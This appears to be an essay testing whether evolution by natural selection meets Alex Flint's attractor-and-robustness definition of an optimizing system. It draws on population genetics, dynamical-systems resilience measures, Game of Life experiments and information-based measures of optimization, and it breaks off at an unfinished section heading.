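# Does evolution by natural selection count as an optimizing system? Attractors, robustness and the evidence from biology

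## Natural selection, attractors and the question that joins them

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. The British naturalists Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea together in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length the following year in *On the Origin of Species*. Natural selection is the best-known part of the theory of evolution, but evolution covers any change over generations in what a population inherits, including change that selection does not cause.

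The idea of an attractor comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby and then stays in, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there. Some researchers use attractors to define what it means for a process to optimize something, and evolution is an obvious test case for such a definition.

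### Selection, drift and the fitness landscape

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes one of Darwin's own examples, in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. Darwin called this selection by analogy with the work of dog and pigeon breeders, although nobody chooses in the wild. Any population, even one of elephants, would keep growing if nothing checked it, but food runs short, predators and disease kill some animals, and only some of the young ever breed.

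In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the argument for natural selection to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents that contribute heavily to later generations tend to have offspring that do the same. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as these principles hold. The principles don't require DNA or even scarcity. A mixture of two bacterial strains with more broth than it can use will still evolve if one strain divides faster than the other. The same reasoning applies to self-copying molecules in a test tube and to whole species, although Lewontin thought in 1970 that there was very little direct evidence for selection on anything but individuals.

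A population can meet these conditions without changing. Suppose each of two types does better when it is the rarer one. Whichever falls below half will then gain on the other, and the mixture settles at fifty-fifty. Darwin explained a lasting mixture like this in some plant species, which have two forms of flower on separate plants. He took the arrangement to be an adaptation that helps the plants cross with one another, so neither form drives out the other. Selection can therefore keep a population stable as well as change it, and the stable state can include more than one type.

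A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops or functions, and an allele is a variant of a gene. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is the set of physical and behavioural traits it develops. New alleles arise by mutation, a change in the DNA that is often a copying error.

Fitness, in this literature, is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism in a given environment. The environment matters because legs that help on open ground may be a burden in thick forest. Fitness is an expected value because chance events, such as lightning, can kill the fittest wolf before it breeds. Differences in fitness can change allele frequencies quickly. In Lewontin's example, evening primrose (*Oenothera*) pollen with one allele has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the alternative. If no other selection opposed this, the frequency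 of the disadvantaged allele would drop to a tenth of its former value in about 2.3 generations.

Genetic drift is random change in the frequencies of alleles, and it is stronger in smaller populations. Suppose an allele has no effect on fitness and makes up half the copies of its gene. If only ten copies go into the next generation, chance alone will move the allele's share by twenty percentage points or more about one time in three. With a thousand copies, a change that large practically never happens. In a small population, a useful allele can therefore vanish and a mildly harmful one can take over. The philosopher Roberta Millstein describes selection as a sampling process that discriminates between types, which would make drift sampling that does not discriminate. Philosophers still dispute how cleanly the two can be separated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

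Biologists often picture natural selection as movement across a landscape. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the image in the early 1930s, and Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) still use it in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. Each location is a genotype, and the height of the ground there is its fitness. Genotypes that differ by a single mutation are neighbours, and a fitness peak is a genotype that no single mutation improves. Because fitter types leave more offspring, selection tends to move a population uphill. But the population may stop on a low peak, since every path to a higher one leads first through less fit genotypes.

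The picture understates how many directions evolution can take. A hiker has only a few, whereas a gene a hundred DNA letters long has three hundred neighbours one letter away, so a genotype that looks trapped on a paper map may have a way out. The landscape also depends on the environment, and for microbes a change in temperature or drug concentration can shift the peaks. Li and colleagues call this moving landscape a fitness seascape.

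### A ball in a valley

A ball placed on the side of a valley rolls to the lowest point and stays there. Its position is its state, and all the positions it could occupy make up its configuration space. The path it traces through that space over time is its trajectory. The lowest point is an attractor, and all the positions from which the ball would end up there form the attractor's basin of attraction. The ridge around the valley is the rim of the basin, and a ball that starts on the far side ends up somewhere else. Principia Cybernetica, a website on systems theory, compares attractors to lakes, because rain that falls on one side of a divide runs into one lake and rain that falls a little way off may run into another.

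A perturbation is an outside change to the system's state while the system is running. The ball comes back if it is kicked partway up the slope, but not if it is kicked over the ridge.

*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines an attractor mathematically as a set of states that every trajectory converges on if it starts close enough. The set may be a single resting point, but the system can also keep moving, either in a cycle, such as a regular rise and fall in the numbers of predators and their prey, or chaotically within a region it never leaves.

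Mathematicians have not agreed on a single definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and based his own on the informal idea that an attractor is where most points end up, deliberately leaving out stability. One of his examples amounts to a runner on a circular track who only runs clockwise and slows towards a halt as he approaches the starting line. Wherever he begins, he ends at the line, so it is an attractor in Milnor's sense. But if he is pushed one step past it, he has to run the whole lap to get back. A state can therefore draw everything in eventually without being stable against small pushes. The distinction is relevant to evolution, since a lineage might regain an old form only after a very long detour.

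Basins also differ in size, which can be measured in more than one way. Morr and colleagues define the minimal critical shock as the shortest distance from the attractor to a state that does not lead back to it, which is the smallest push that could send the system elsewhere. Their basin stability is the probability that a starting state, drawn at random from the plausible ones, leads to the attractor. A basin can score high on one measure and low on the other. A long, narrow valley may take up most of the map, so that nearly every ball ends up in it, and still have sides so close to its floor that a modest sideways push sends the ball over. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, adds that small pushes in quick succession affect a system differently from one large push. Under repeated pushes the steepness of the slope matters a great deal, because the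 ball has to roll back before the next push arrives.

Meyer also warns against taking the ball too literally. It has no momentum, so it moves as if through treacle, at a speed that depends only on the slope beneath it, and never overshoots. Her more important point is that one can disturb such a system either by moving the ball or by reshaping the valley. In a lake model she discusses, phosphorus washing in from the surrounding land can turn clear water murky by reshaping the valley, and in the worst cases the water would not clear again even if the inflow stopped altogether. A change of climate may do something similar to an animal population by altering which types are fit without changing any genes.

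Whether a system counts as resilient also depends on the timescale. Meyer cites work in which the same system counts as resilient over fifty years but not over twenty. Evolution runs for millions of years, so a recovery that looks far too slow to a wildlife manager may look quick to a palaeontologist.

To apply these ideas to a population, we must define its state, most simply as the frequency of an allele. If 30 percent of the copies of a gene are of one type, the population is like a ball three tenths of the way along a line. Selection moves the ball along the line, and drift shifts it randomly each generation. Balls roll downhill but populations climb fitness landscapes, so a fitness peak corresponds to a valley floor. The match is imperfect because a point on Wright's map represents one genotype, while a real population contains many.

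### Does evolution qualify?

Darwin argued that the vertebrate eye, which looks designed, could develop from a patch of light-sensitive tissue through many rounds of selection, each making a small improvement. Evolution has since become a standard example of optimization without a designer, so it is natural to ask whether it meets a proposed definition of optimization, and on what grounds. If it does not, either the definition is too narrow or people have been speaking loosely when they describe evolution as optimization.

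The definitions at issue come from research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of starting states to a small set of target states, despite perturbations. The definition depends only on what the system does, so a system can qualify without having intentions or representing a goal. Flint refers in passing to life on Earth as an optimizing system but does not specify its basin or target set, and he mentions natural selection only in an aside about how a tree grows.

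Under this definition, selection's lack of foresight, a familiar objection, doesn't disqualify it as an optimizing system. A ball in a valley passes Flint's test without any foresight. The test requires a system to tend toward some set of states, to reach them from many different starting points, and to keep heading toward them after being knocked off course. It isn't obvious that an evolving population meets any of these requirements, and the evidence seems to conflict.

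Mass extinctions seem to count against the idea that evolution recovers from disturbance. Several times in the past half-billion years, a large share of all species has died out within a geologically short span, and the groups that flourished afterwards were often not the ones that had flourished before. Genetic drift, which constantly changes populations at random regardless of fitness, may keep a population from settling in any one state. Contingency, the dependence of an evolutionary outcome on chance events or on the particular history before it, is a third problem. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if one could replay the tape of life from an earlier point. If each replay came out differently, it would be hard to name a small set of states toward which evolution tends.

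Convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, is evidence for the attractor view. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that projects an image onto a retina, but their last common ancestor had no such eye. A broad basin of attraction would produce roughly this pattern of similar results from different starting points. The same pattern would also appear if physics allows only a few ways to build a good eye, and a defender of the attractor view would have to say whether that is a rival explanation or just a description of the basin.

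How these facts weigh against each other may depend on the level of description, which is how finely one tells states apart. *Triceratops* died out in an extinction and has not evolved again, but rhinoceroses have evolved since. Someone who compares DNA sequences will not see the rhinoceros as a return to an earlier state. Someone who compares body forms may hesitate, because both are heavy four-legged animals with horns on their heads. An ecologist who asks only whether there is again a large animal that eats plants will see a return.

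## What the attractor and robustness definitions require

To apply Flint's definition, one must first decide which states count as the same. That decision determines, for example, whether a rhinoceros counts as a return of *Triceratops*. The definition also requires the target set, the states the system heads for, to be much smaller than the basin.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts both the thing that changes and whatever changes it as part of the system. When builders put up a house, the system includes the builders, the bricks, the food and the blueprint. Knocking down a wall at night is a disturbance to the system, which the builders repair in the morning. Removing the builders pushes the system out of its basin of attraction.

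### A program that corrects itself, and three measures

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It holds a guess, x, and at each step moves x a little in whichever direction lowers (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still finish with the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give meaningless output if their data were changed partway through.

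This robustness covers a single variable, and even for a program of a few lines, Flint overestimates the basin. He includes every number the computer can represent. But (x² − 2)² is also zero at minus the square root of two, so a guess of −1 converges there instead. A guess of exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. With his step size, a guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then diverges.

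Both roots could be included in the target set, since Flint allows target sets with several members. A ball in a valley with several low points may settle in a different one after a kick, and it still counts as an optimizing system. But each added member makes the claim that the system heads for the target set less informative.

Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is the range and size of disturbances a system can absorb while still moving toward its target. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another street, but not from having the memory that holds its software scrambled. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, while a tree does not divide at all. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target that it would reach equally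 well. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory would do this, but no change that small would send a ball to a different valley floor. The tree falls in between, because growing leaves of another shape would take the same edit to the DNA in all its cells.

Only robustness affects whether a system qualifies, and Flint treats it as a matter of degree. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, so the ball and the robot together are more robust than the ball alone. They also have new weak points, because one flipped bit might disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top. Calling a system robust therefore means little without specifying which disturbances it can withstand.

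### Five verdicts

Flint's main biological example is a single tree in a sealed block of ground and air, a hundred metres on each side. The configuration space is every arrangement of the atoms in the block, nearly all of which are just gas. The target set is the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as the soil, the air and its own biology allow. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, from a seed upwards. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still reaches full size, and Flint adds that it would sprout again even if the trunk were cut through. The tree qualifies as an optimizing system because he chose a coarse target, and it would have failed if he had required the same branches in the same places.

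Flint argues that billiard balls are not an optimizing system because, although they always come to rest, moving one of them along the way changes where they stop. This is true of their positions, but the argument is less convincing if the target set is "all the balls at rest". The balls reach that set from any start and after any nudge, and it is a tiny part of the space of positions and speeds. The ball in the valley also stops only because of friction, yet Flint counts it as an optimizing system. A commenter from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory raised a similar objection, using balls that end up in the pockets.

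Flint says a satellite in orbit does not count as an optimizing system because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. Near the end of the essay, though, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a repeating loop. These claims conflict, and the first is right. Nearby trajectories converge on a limit cycle, whereas a satellite nudged into a slightly higher orbit stays there. A population that appears to cycle may therefore not be on an attractor.

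The same reader pointed out that a real satellite in low orbit does have a target. Thin air slows it down until it becomes "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth". If it has thrusters that correct its course, its target is the orbit. Air drag is part of the system in the first case and a disturbance in the second. Biologists face a similar choice over genetic drift, which they can treat as part of evolution or as a disturbance to it.

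The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap as a counterexample to loose definitions of an optimizer. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those the water could otherwise take. Flint argues that the cap is not an optimizer because the basin and the target set are the same. The water starts inside and stays inside, and a molecule placed outside does not return. By the same reasoning, a species that stays unchanged for a long time is not in itself evidence of an attractor, since it may never have had to return from a different state.

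Flint's last case is the whole universe, which drifts towards maximum disorder from wherever it starts. He rejects it as an optimizing system, or at most calls it an extremely weak one, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target set takes up nearly the whole basin.

### Scoring the outcome instead

Flint was partly responding to an older proposal. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) measured how unlikely a process's result would have been by chance. His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. If N outcomes are possible and n of them are at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(N/n) bits. For example, a process that produces the fourth best of 1,024 possible outcomes scores log₂(256), or 8 bits. Each further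 bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good. When there are too many outcomes to count, one weights regions of the outcome space instead.

The ranking of outcomes needs a justification. Yudkowsky imagines thirty coin flips that give a random-looking string. If we could claim that some mind wanted exactly that string, the result would score thirty bits. He therefore requires a supposed preference to save more information in predicting other events than it takes to describe. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, since "it always lands heads" is a shorter description. Talk of optimization is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it, especially when we keep interfering.

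That last remark comes close to Flint's robustness, but the two measures can disagree. A bird's wing scores very high on Yudkowsky's measure, given a ranking that favours flight, because scarcely any random arrangement of the same atoms would fly. The score doesn't measure whether evolution would produce wings again from another start, or whether a lineage that lost them would regain them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also objected that the score ignores the number of attempts. A process that tries a trillion candidates and keeps the best gets the same score as one that finds it immediately, which matters for natural selection because most of its candidates die. However, Yudkowsky's measure quantifies how small the target is, while Flint's definition only requires it to be small.

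### Objections to Flint's definition

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Flint's essay for the *2020 Review*, in which readers of the online forum LessWrong looked back at that year's posts. She called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a push will, by definition, still go to the target. Without the clause, Flint's definition is the ordinary mathematical definition of an attractor.

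She is right about a single push, but some disturbances never stop. A system that closes a tenth of the distance to its target each year, and also receives a random push each year, may never leave its basin, but it will never settle either. If the pushes are typically one unit long, it will hover around the target at a typical distance of about 2.3 units. Whether that counts as reaching the target depends on how wide we drew the target set, so the clause adds a requirement for a system under constant disturbance.

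Kosoy's other main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In her sense of the word, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, dangerous AI falls in the same class as pandemics and runaway global warming, since bacteria tend robustly towards infecting people. This is a good objection to Flint's claims about AI, which rely heavily on the concept. It matters less for the question about evolution, but it limits what a positive answer would mean, because a ball in a valley also meets Flint's conditions.

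Other readers also found the definition too easy to satisfy. A metal bar meets it, because the bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold. Flint conceded in the comments that a black hole swallowing its galaxy would qualify. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's attempt to find a formal definition, acknowledges that no accepted one exists. Like Flint, it counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting ones. It also warns that one can take any history and declare its exact outcome to have been the target. The temptation is strong with evolution, because whatever is alive today can look like the goal.

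Another objection is that the relative size of the target depends on the choice of configuration space. A program that sets an 8-bit variable to zero sends 256 possible states into one. With a 64-bit variable, it sends some 18 billion billion states into one, although the task is no harder. The commenter who raised this suggested choosing the simplest configuration space that fits, but admitted that two people might still choose differently. In biology, a gene 100 DNA letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and almost any set of sequences one might name is tiny by comparison. It seems fairer to compare the target with the states a population might plausibly have started from, as Morr and colleagues do for basin stability.

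One commenter described someone whose only goal is to travel as fast as possible. However fast he goes, he would rather go faster, so there is no set of target states for him to reach. Flint agreed that his definition can't handle a system like this, which has a direction but no end point. He was reluctant to replace the target set with a ranking of states, because one can invent a ranking to fit any behaviour, which would make everything an optimizer. The commenter doubted that, because a rock in an otherwise empty universe stays wherever one puts it, and the only ranking that fits is one that rates all places equally. Flint partly agreed, provided that a flat ranking counts as no optimization. Neither of them settled how to measure flatness. Systems with no end point are still relevant to evolution, since fitness might go on rising without the population ever settling.

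### Does anything physical shrink its state space?

One commenter objects that a basin emptying into a smaller target set seems to require entropy to fall, which doesn't happen in a closed system. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what one can see of a system. If the objection held, it would rule out every example. But when a mushroom grows from spores sealed up with soil and air, there are more ways to arrange the atoms of the final state, waste heat included, than there were at the start, so entropy has risen.

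Daniel C (2025), reporting on work with Aram Ebtekar in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, accepts the premise. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states of the universe never merge into one. Many starts can lead to the same end only in a part of the universe, and the information about where that part started has to go somewhere else. He lists three ways this can happen:

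- The system can give off heat, which carries the information into the surroundings.
- It can store the information. In the physicists' thought experiment of Maxwell's demon, a tiny doorkeeper lets gas particles through from left to right only, until they are all on the right. For a thousand particles that might have started on either side, the demon ends up with a thousand records of which side each came from.
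- It can use information it already has. Someone who holds an accurate list of which switches in a building are up can turn them all down without losing anything, because the list still records how they were.

Organisms mostly use the first way, taking in food or sunlight and giving off heat. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008, that we can put the variables we care about in order as long as we move the disorder into ones we don't, such as a photon that escapes into space.

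I think this answer succeeds, but it conflicts with Flint's insistence that one should always analyse a complete physical system, down to its atoms. Nothing converges at that level. Convergence appears only when one describes part of the system or describes it coarsely, for example by the frequency of an allele or the shape of a body. Flint also admits that any sealed system eventually runs down, including the tree. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or saying that a system heads for its target only up to some time T. The Sun provides that power for life on Earth, and specifying a time limit is useful in any case.

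### An exact version in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define Flint's terms exactly in a world simple enough to check. They used John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Nobody intervenes after the start.

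Here a pattern is any state of the board, and the pattern under study, p, is placed in various surroundings, c. Given a set of target states P and a collection of surroundings C, p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the board that starts with p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P. The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest C for which this holds. A system looks more like an optimizer as C grows and P shrinks.

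Their clearest positive case is the eater, a small pattern that destroys certain travelling patterns, called gliders, when they run into it, and then recovers its own shape. Its target is a board containing only the eater, and many boards with an eater and an approaching glider end up there. They compare it to the ball in the valley. The glider resembles the satellite, since a collision can redirect it and it doesn't recover its old path. A block, four live cells in a square, resembles the bottle cap.

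The block is a less clear case than that. One commenter noted that it recovers from the loss of any one of its cells. The three remaining cells each have two live neighbours, so they survive, and the empty corner has three, so it becomes live again. But a single extra cell beside the block can destroy it. The block has a very small basin, and whether it counts as an optimizing system depends on how large a basin one requires.

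Krakovna and Kumar also withdrew their verdict that the empty board is an optimizing system. They had counted it as one because a few stray cells on it soon die out, but every finite pattern is robust in this way to stray cells that land far enough from it. By the same reasoning, every finite pattern would be an optimizing system. Their definitions also allow a trivial target. If P contains every board with p on it, then p reaches P at once in any surroundings.

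Two of their ideas carry over to biology. A pattern achieves the target P if the board enters P at some step, and fixes P if the board stays in P from some step on. A lineage that evolves a trait and then loses it has achieved the target without fixing it. They also treat disturbances as part of the starting state. A glider due to hit the pattern after a hundred steps is already part of the surroundings, just as an asteroid on course for the Earth is already part of the solar system. They left open how to measure the size of P or C. They considered counting the states in the set and measuring how long a description it needs, and found neither clearly right.

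### Persistence and plasticity

Biologists and philosophers had worked on much the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to explain, without crediting all living things with intentions, why they seem to pursue goals. Gerd Sommerhoff in the 1950s and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in the 1960s and 1970s both tried to define goal-directed behaviour by its outward pattern. The biologist Daniel McShea, who builds on their work, describes that pattern as persistence, the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find such a path from many starting points. A bacterium swimming towards food shows both, because it corrects its course after a current pushes it aside and will approach the food from any direction.

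Nagel wanted to exclude pendulums, which also return to rest, so he required a disturbance and the response that corrects it to be independent of each other. The weather and a person's sweating are independent, but the displacement of a pendulum fixes the force that pulls it back. Flint doesn't require this independence, so the ball in the valley meets his definition but would probably fail Nagel's. McShea applies his own account to evolution and argues that trends driven by selection are goal-directed to some degree, because the surrounding ecology guides a lineage as the trail of food guides the bacterium. The comparison is suggestive, but its strength depends on how often lineages return after a disturbance, and from how far away.

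Plasticity corresponds to Flint's broad basin and persistence to his clause about perturbations. Kosoy's objection applies here too, since a perturbed system is in effect starting again from a new state. But showing plasticity requires comparing lineages or populations that began in different states, while showing persistence requires perturbing a single population and following it over time.

### Four conditions for an evolving population

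An evolving population counts as an optimizing system, for a given target and at a given level of description, if it meets these conditions:

1. **A small target, named in advance.** Someone has to say which states count as arrival before looking at where evolution went, and has to compare their number, by some stated measure, with the states the population could plausibly have started from.
2. **Arrival from different starts.** Populations that begin with different genes, bodies or ways of life have to end up in the target set, and more of them than chance would bring there.
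3. **Return after disturbance.** A population that something has pushed out of the target set has to come back to it. Where the disturbance never stops, as with drift, the population has to stay close.
4. **A stated time span.** The arrival and the return have to happen within a period that one fixes beforehand, whether that is a few hundred generations of bacteria or fifty million years.

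## What an evolving population could be heading towards

Flint's definition can't be used to decide whether evolution is an optimizing system until someone specifies a configuration space and a target set. One person who tried to do this was the researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory who pointed out that satellites tend to end up as scorched junk. A colleague posted her proposal in the comments on *The ground of optimization*.

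### A planet in balance

Her configuration space is every arrangement of matter on a planet. The basin of attraction is every arrangement that contains living things, and the target set is those in which the kinds of organism and their numbers stay roughly stable. She expects evolution to lead there because predators and prey evolve together until they are about equally good at surviving. A predator that became far better than its prey would eat them all and then starve, leaving the remaining animals in balance. She thinks the same holds after a change of climate.

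She adds that life can be in balance in many ways, just as bumpy ground has many valleys. She therefore thinks it is wrong to say that natural selection optimized for intelligence, because life just fell into a valley where intelligence happened, and it may not have reached the bottom. If humans destroyed themselves through their own success and some intelligent animals survived, one could equally say that natural selection had optimized for less-than-human intelligence. She also stresses that a target in this sense need not be better than any other state.

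The proposal does name its target in advance, but the target is very broad. A planet covered in one kind of bacterium would qualify if the numbers held steady, and so would the few species left after a predator had eaten the rest. Like "at rest" for billiard balls, "stable" describes how fast the state is changing without specifying which state it is. Stability also depends on the timescale, since a forest that looks the same for a century may replace all its species over ten million years. And a population can reach a balance without natural selection. Fish with no heritable differences would still multiply until a pond could feed no more of them.

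Her last point is that Flint's definition requires a system only to tend towards its target, not to reach it. On a billiard table with very little friction, most balls would drop into the pockets, although a few might stop short. She would say the table still tends towards having every ball in a pocket. Life might likewise tend towards a balance that it never reaches because the climate keeps changing. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it makes a claim about evolution harder to refute. Anyone defending such a claim needs a measure of distance from the target, so that others can check whether the distance shrinks when the disturbances ease.

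### Other targets

For a single population, the obvious candidate is a fitness peak. If the population's state is its allele frequencies, the target might be every state in which at least 95 percent of the copies of each gene match the peak genotype. Biologists can identify this target in advance by measuring fitness separately, for instance by growing two strains of bacteria together for a day before letting a mixed population evolve for hundreds of generations. The target is also small, covering a twentieth of the range of possible frequencies for one gene with two alleles and a smaller share with each additional gene. But a fitness landscape may have thousands of peaks, and if the target includes all of them, the claim is only that the population will stop somewhere uphill of where it started.

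For body forms, the target could be the shapes that suit a given way of life. This target can be defined without looking at what evolved, since an engineer who had never seen a tuna or a dolphin could work out from the physics of water which shapes let a large animal swim fast. But nobody can list all possible bodies, so biologists have to judge the size of the target from a few measurements, such as the ratio of length to width. The target becomes trivial if "suited to the Arctic" means having the features that Arctic animals have, because every Arctic animal is then suited by definition.

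A coarser target is a community in which every ecological role has an occupant. Many different sets of species would then count as the same state, which is why the fossil record after mass extinctions matters so much for this candidate. This target risks being circular, because biologists often learn that a role exists by finding an animal that fills it. They can avoid this by defining a role by its resource. For example, an island with grubs living in dead wood and nothing that eats them has an unfilled role for a grub-eater.

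The claim that evolution heads for whatever is fit now relabels the outcome as the target, which *Defining optimization* warns against. Fitness depends on the environment, which includes other evolving organisms, so nobody can list the target states beforehand. Whichever organisms survive a drought or an asteroid will look like the fit ones, so no outcome could count against the claim.

If biologists measure fitness as expected reproductive success, before the outcome is known, the claim that populations move towards higher current fitness is testable and partly true. It is false whenever drift lets a mildly harmful allele take over. However, the claim describes only a direction of change, and Flint's definition requires a set of states for the system to move towards.

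"Life persists" has the opposite problem, because it is easy to name in advance but isn't smaller than its basin. If the basin is every arrangement with living things in it, the target is the same set, and life resembles the water in a capped bottle. Flint writes that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies", and that an existential catastrophe would be life on Earth passing its outer rim. If persistence is the target, nothing short of that catastrophe takes life off target, so life has no smaller deviations to recover from. Life's survival for billions of years then shows only that it has not yet crossed the rim.

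The Applied Physics Laboratory researcher thought that Flint had dismissed the bottle too quickly, because he had chosen a basin equal to the target. If the bottle stands in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out, every water molecule in the room will eventually hit the cap and end up inside. With the whole room as the basin, the bottle is an optimizing system. She suggested drawing a large basin in every case and judging from the system's behaviour whether it is optimizing.

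One can do the same for life by including lifeless planets in the basin. Life arose on Earth at least once, and if it arises on most planets like the young Earth, "life exists" is a real target with a basin larger than itself. But natural selection can't be what takes a planet from lifeless to living, because it needs things that copy themselves with heritable differences, and a planet has none until chemistry has brought it much of the way to life.

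### Dummy dimensions and a baseline

A target may pass the size test only because of how someone described the states. The reader who objected that a program looks more powerful when it sets a longer variable to zero showed how to do this for any system. If a system has enough dummy dimensions that it resets to zero at every step, its basin can be as large as one likes while the target stays the same size. In biology, one could describe a herd of deer by its allele frequencies and also by the temperature of every carcass it leaves behind. Carcasses always cool to air temperature, so the herd now seems to head for a far smaller fraction of its possible states, although its evolution has not changed.

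Another contributor to these online discussions proposed comparing probabilities instead of counting states. Counting treats all states as equally likely, but a system that reaches a target with few states has achieved little if that was the most likely place to end up anyway. Counting also fails when there are infinitely many states. A program that finds a square root to within a small error has infinitely many acceptable answers, mathematically as many as there are positive numbers, yet it has clearly accomplished something.

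*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of proposed measures, takes its probabilities from a default distribution, which covers what one would expect if an agent did not act. Evolution has no agent, but biologists have a good substitute in the same population evolving without selection. Carcasses in that population also cool, so their being cold has a probability of one in the baseline and adds log₂(1), or zero, bits to the score.

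A baseline of this kind can give a very different answer from counting. Suppose the target is for one allele to take over a population. Without selection or new mutation, drift eventually fixes one allele, and each allele's chance of being fixed equals its current share of the population. An allele that starts at half has a one in two chance of taking over, so its takeover is worth one bit, while the takeover of an allele that starts as a single copy among a thousand is worth about ten bits.

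Population geneticists have measured selection in this way. *The "New Synthesis"* considers a fairly small set of fit genotypes and how well selection can concentrate the distribution of genotypes on it, which is close to Flint's picture of a basin and a target. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of each genotype's probability with selection divided by its probability without, averaged over the distribution with selection. If 1,024 genotypes are equally likely without selection, and selection always leads to the same one, the divergence is 10 bits. If drift alone would have led to that genotype half the time, the divergence is one bit.

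*A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) uses the same quantity to measure how far selection concentrates populations around states of high fitness. It also describes a limit that Mustonen and Lässig derived in 2010. The gain in information cannot exceed 2N times the fitness flux, where N is the size of the population and the flux is the total gain in fitness from changes in its allele frequencies. In a population of 1,000, each bit of information therefore requires a fitness gain of at least 0.035 percent. For the same gain in fitness, the limit allows larger populations to become concentrated in a smaller set of states.

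The weak point is the baseline. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the result depends very strongly on the distribution without selection. It also puts the typical mutation rate at around one in a hundred million per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a lineage that evolves without selection changes only about one letter in ten thousand over ten thousand generations, so its likely states still cluster around its starting point. It would take hundreds of millions of generations for every sequence to become about equally likely. Assuming equal probabilities from the outset will usually make the target look much smaller than it was for the real population.

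### Functional information

When all configurations can reasonably be assumed equally probable, a simple formula measures how small a set of them is. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues explain it in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007), building on work by the biochemist Jack Szostak. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a chosen function to at least a minimum standard, the functional information is −log₂F bits. This has the same form as the score in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, with a function in place of a preference ordering.

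One of their examples is a ten-letter message that brings the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspelt versions. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ (141 trillion) possible messages would work. The formula gives about 37 bits, although the paper prints 36. Lowering the standard so that BURNINGNOW also counts reduces the number of bits.

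Lengthening the message shows how dummy dimensions affect the score. Any message that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST will summon the brigade, whatever letters follow. Adding five letters multiplies both the number of possible messages and the number of working messages that begin this way by 26⁵, so the fraction stays the same. Extra dimensions inflate the score only when the target fixes them, as it does when a system sets every dummy to zero. This makes a target that specifies only what an organism or molecule must do safer than one that specifies its whole state.

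Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, stress that the figure depends on the chosen function. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, scores above zero for at least one reaction and at or near zero for most others. The figure also depends on the environment. They argue that this doesn't make the measure subjective, because the function and the environment can both be specified objectively. The calculation is objective, but someone still has to choose the function, and a biologist who chooses it after seeing the organism is again naming the outcome as the target. They also concede that nobody can yet calculate the figure for most evolving systems, because that would require knowing how every possible configuration performs.

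Wong and colleagues go on to propose a law of nature, that functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. If it holds, the law gives evolution a direction but no set of end states to serve as its target. Functional information can rise through a higher standard of performance or through a larger space of possibilities. The standard can keep rising indefinitely. In the long contest between viruses and cells, for example, each improvement on one side raises the standard for the other. A larger space can increase functional information without any improvement in the organisms, if most of the new possibilities don't work, which is uncomfortably similar to adding dummy dimensions. Wong and colleagues also think that selection favours the invention of new functions, and nobody can list those in advance.

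### One random protein in a hundred billion

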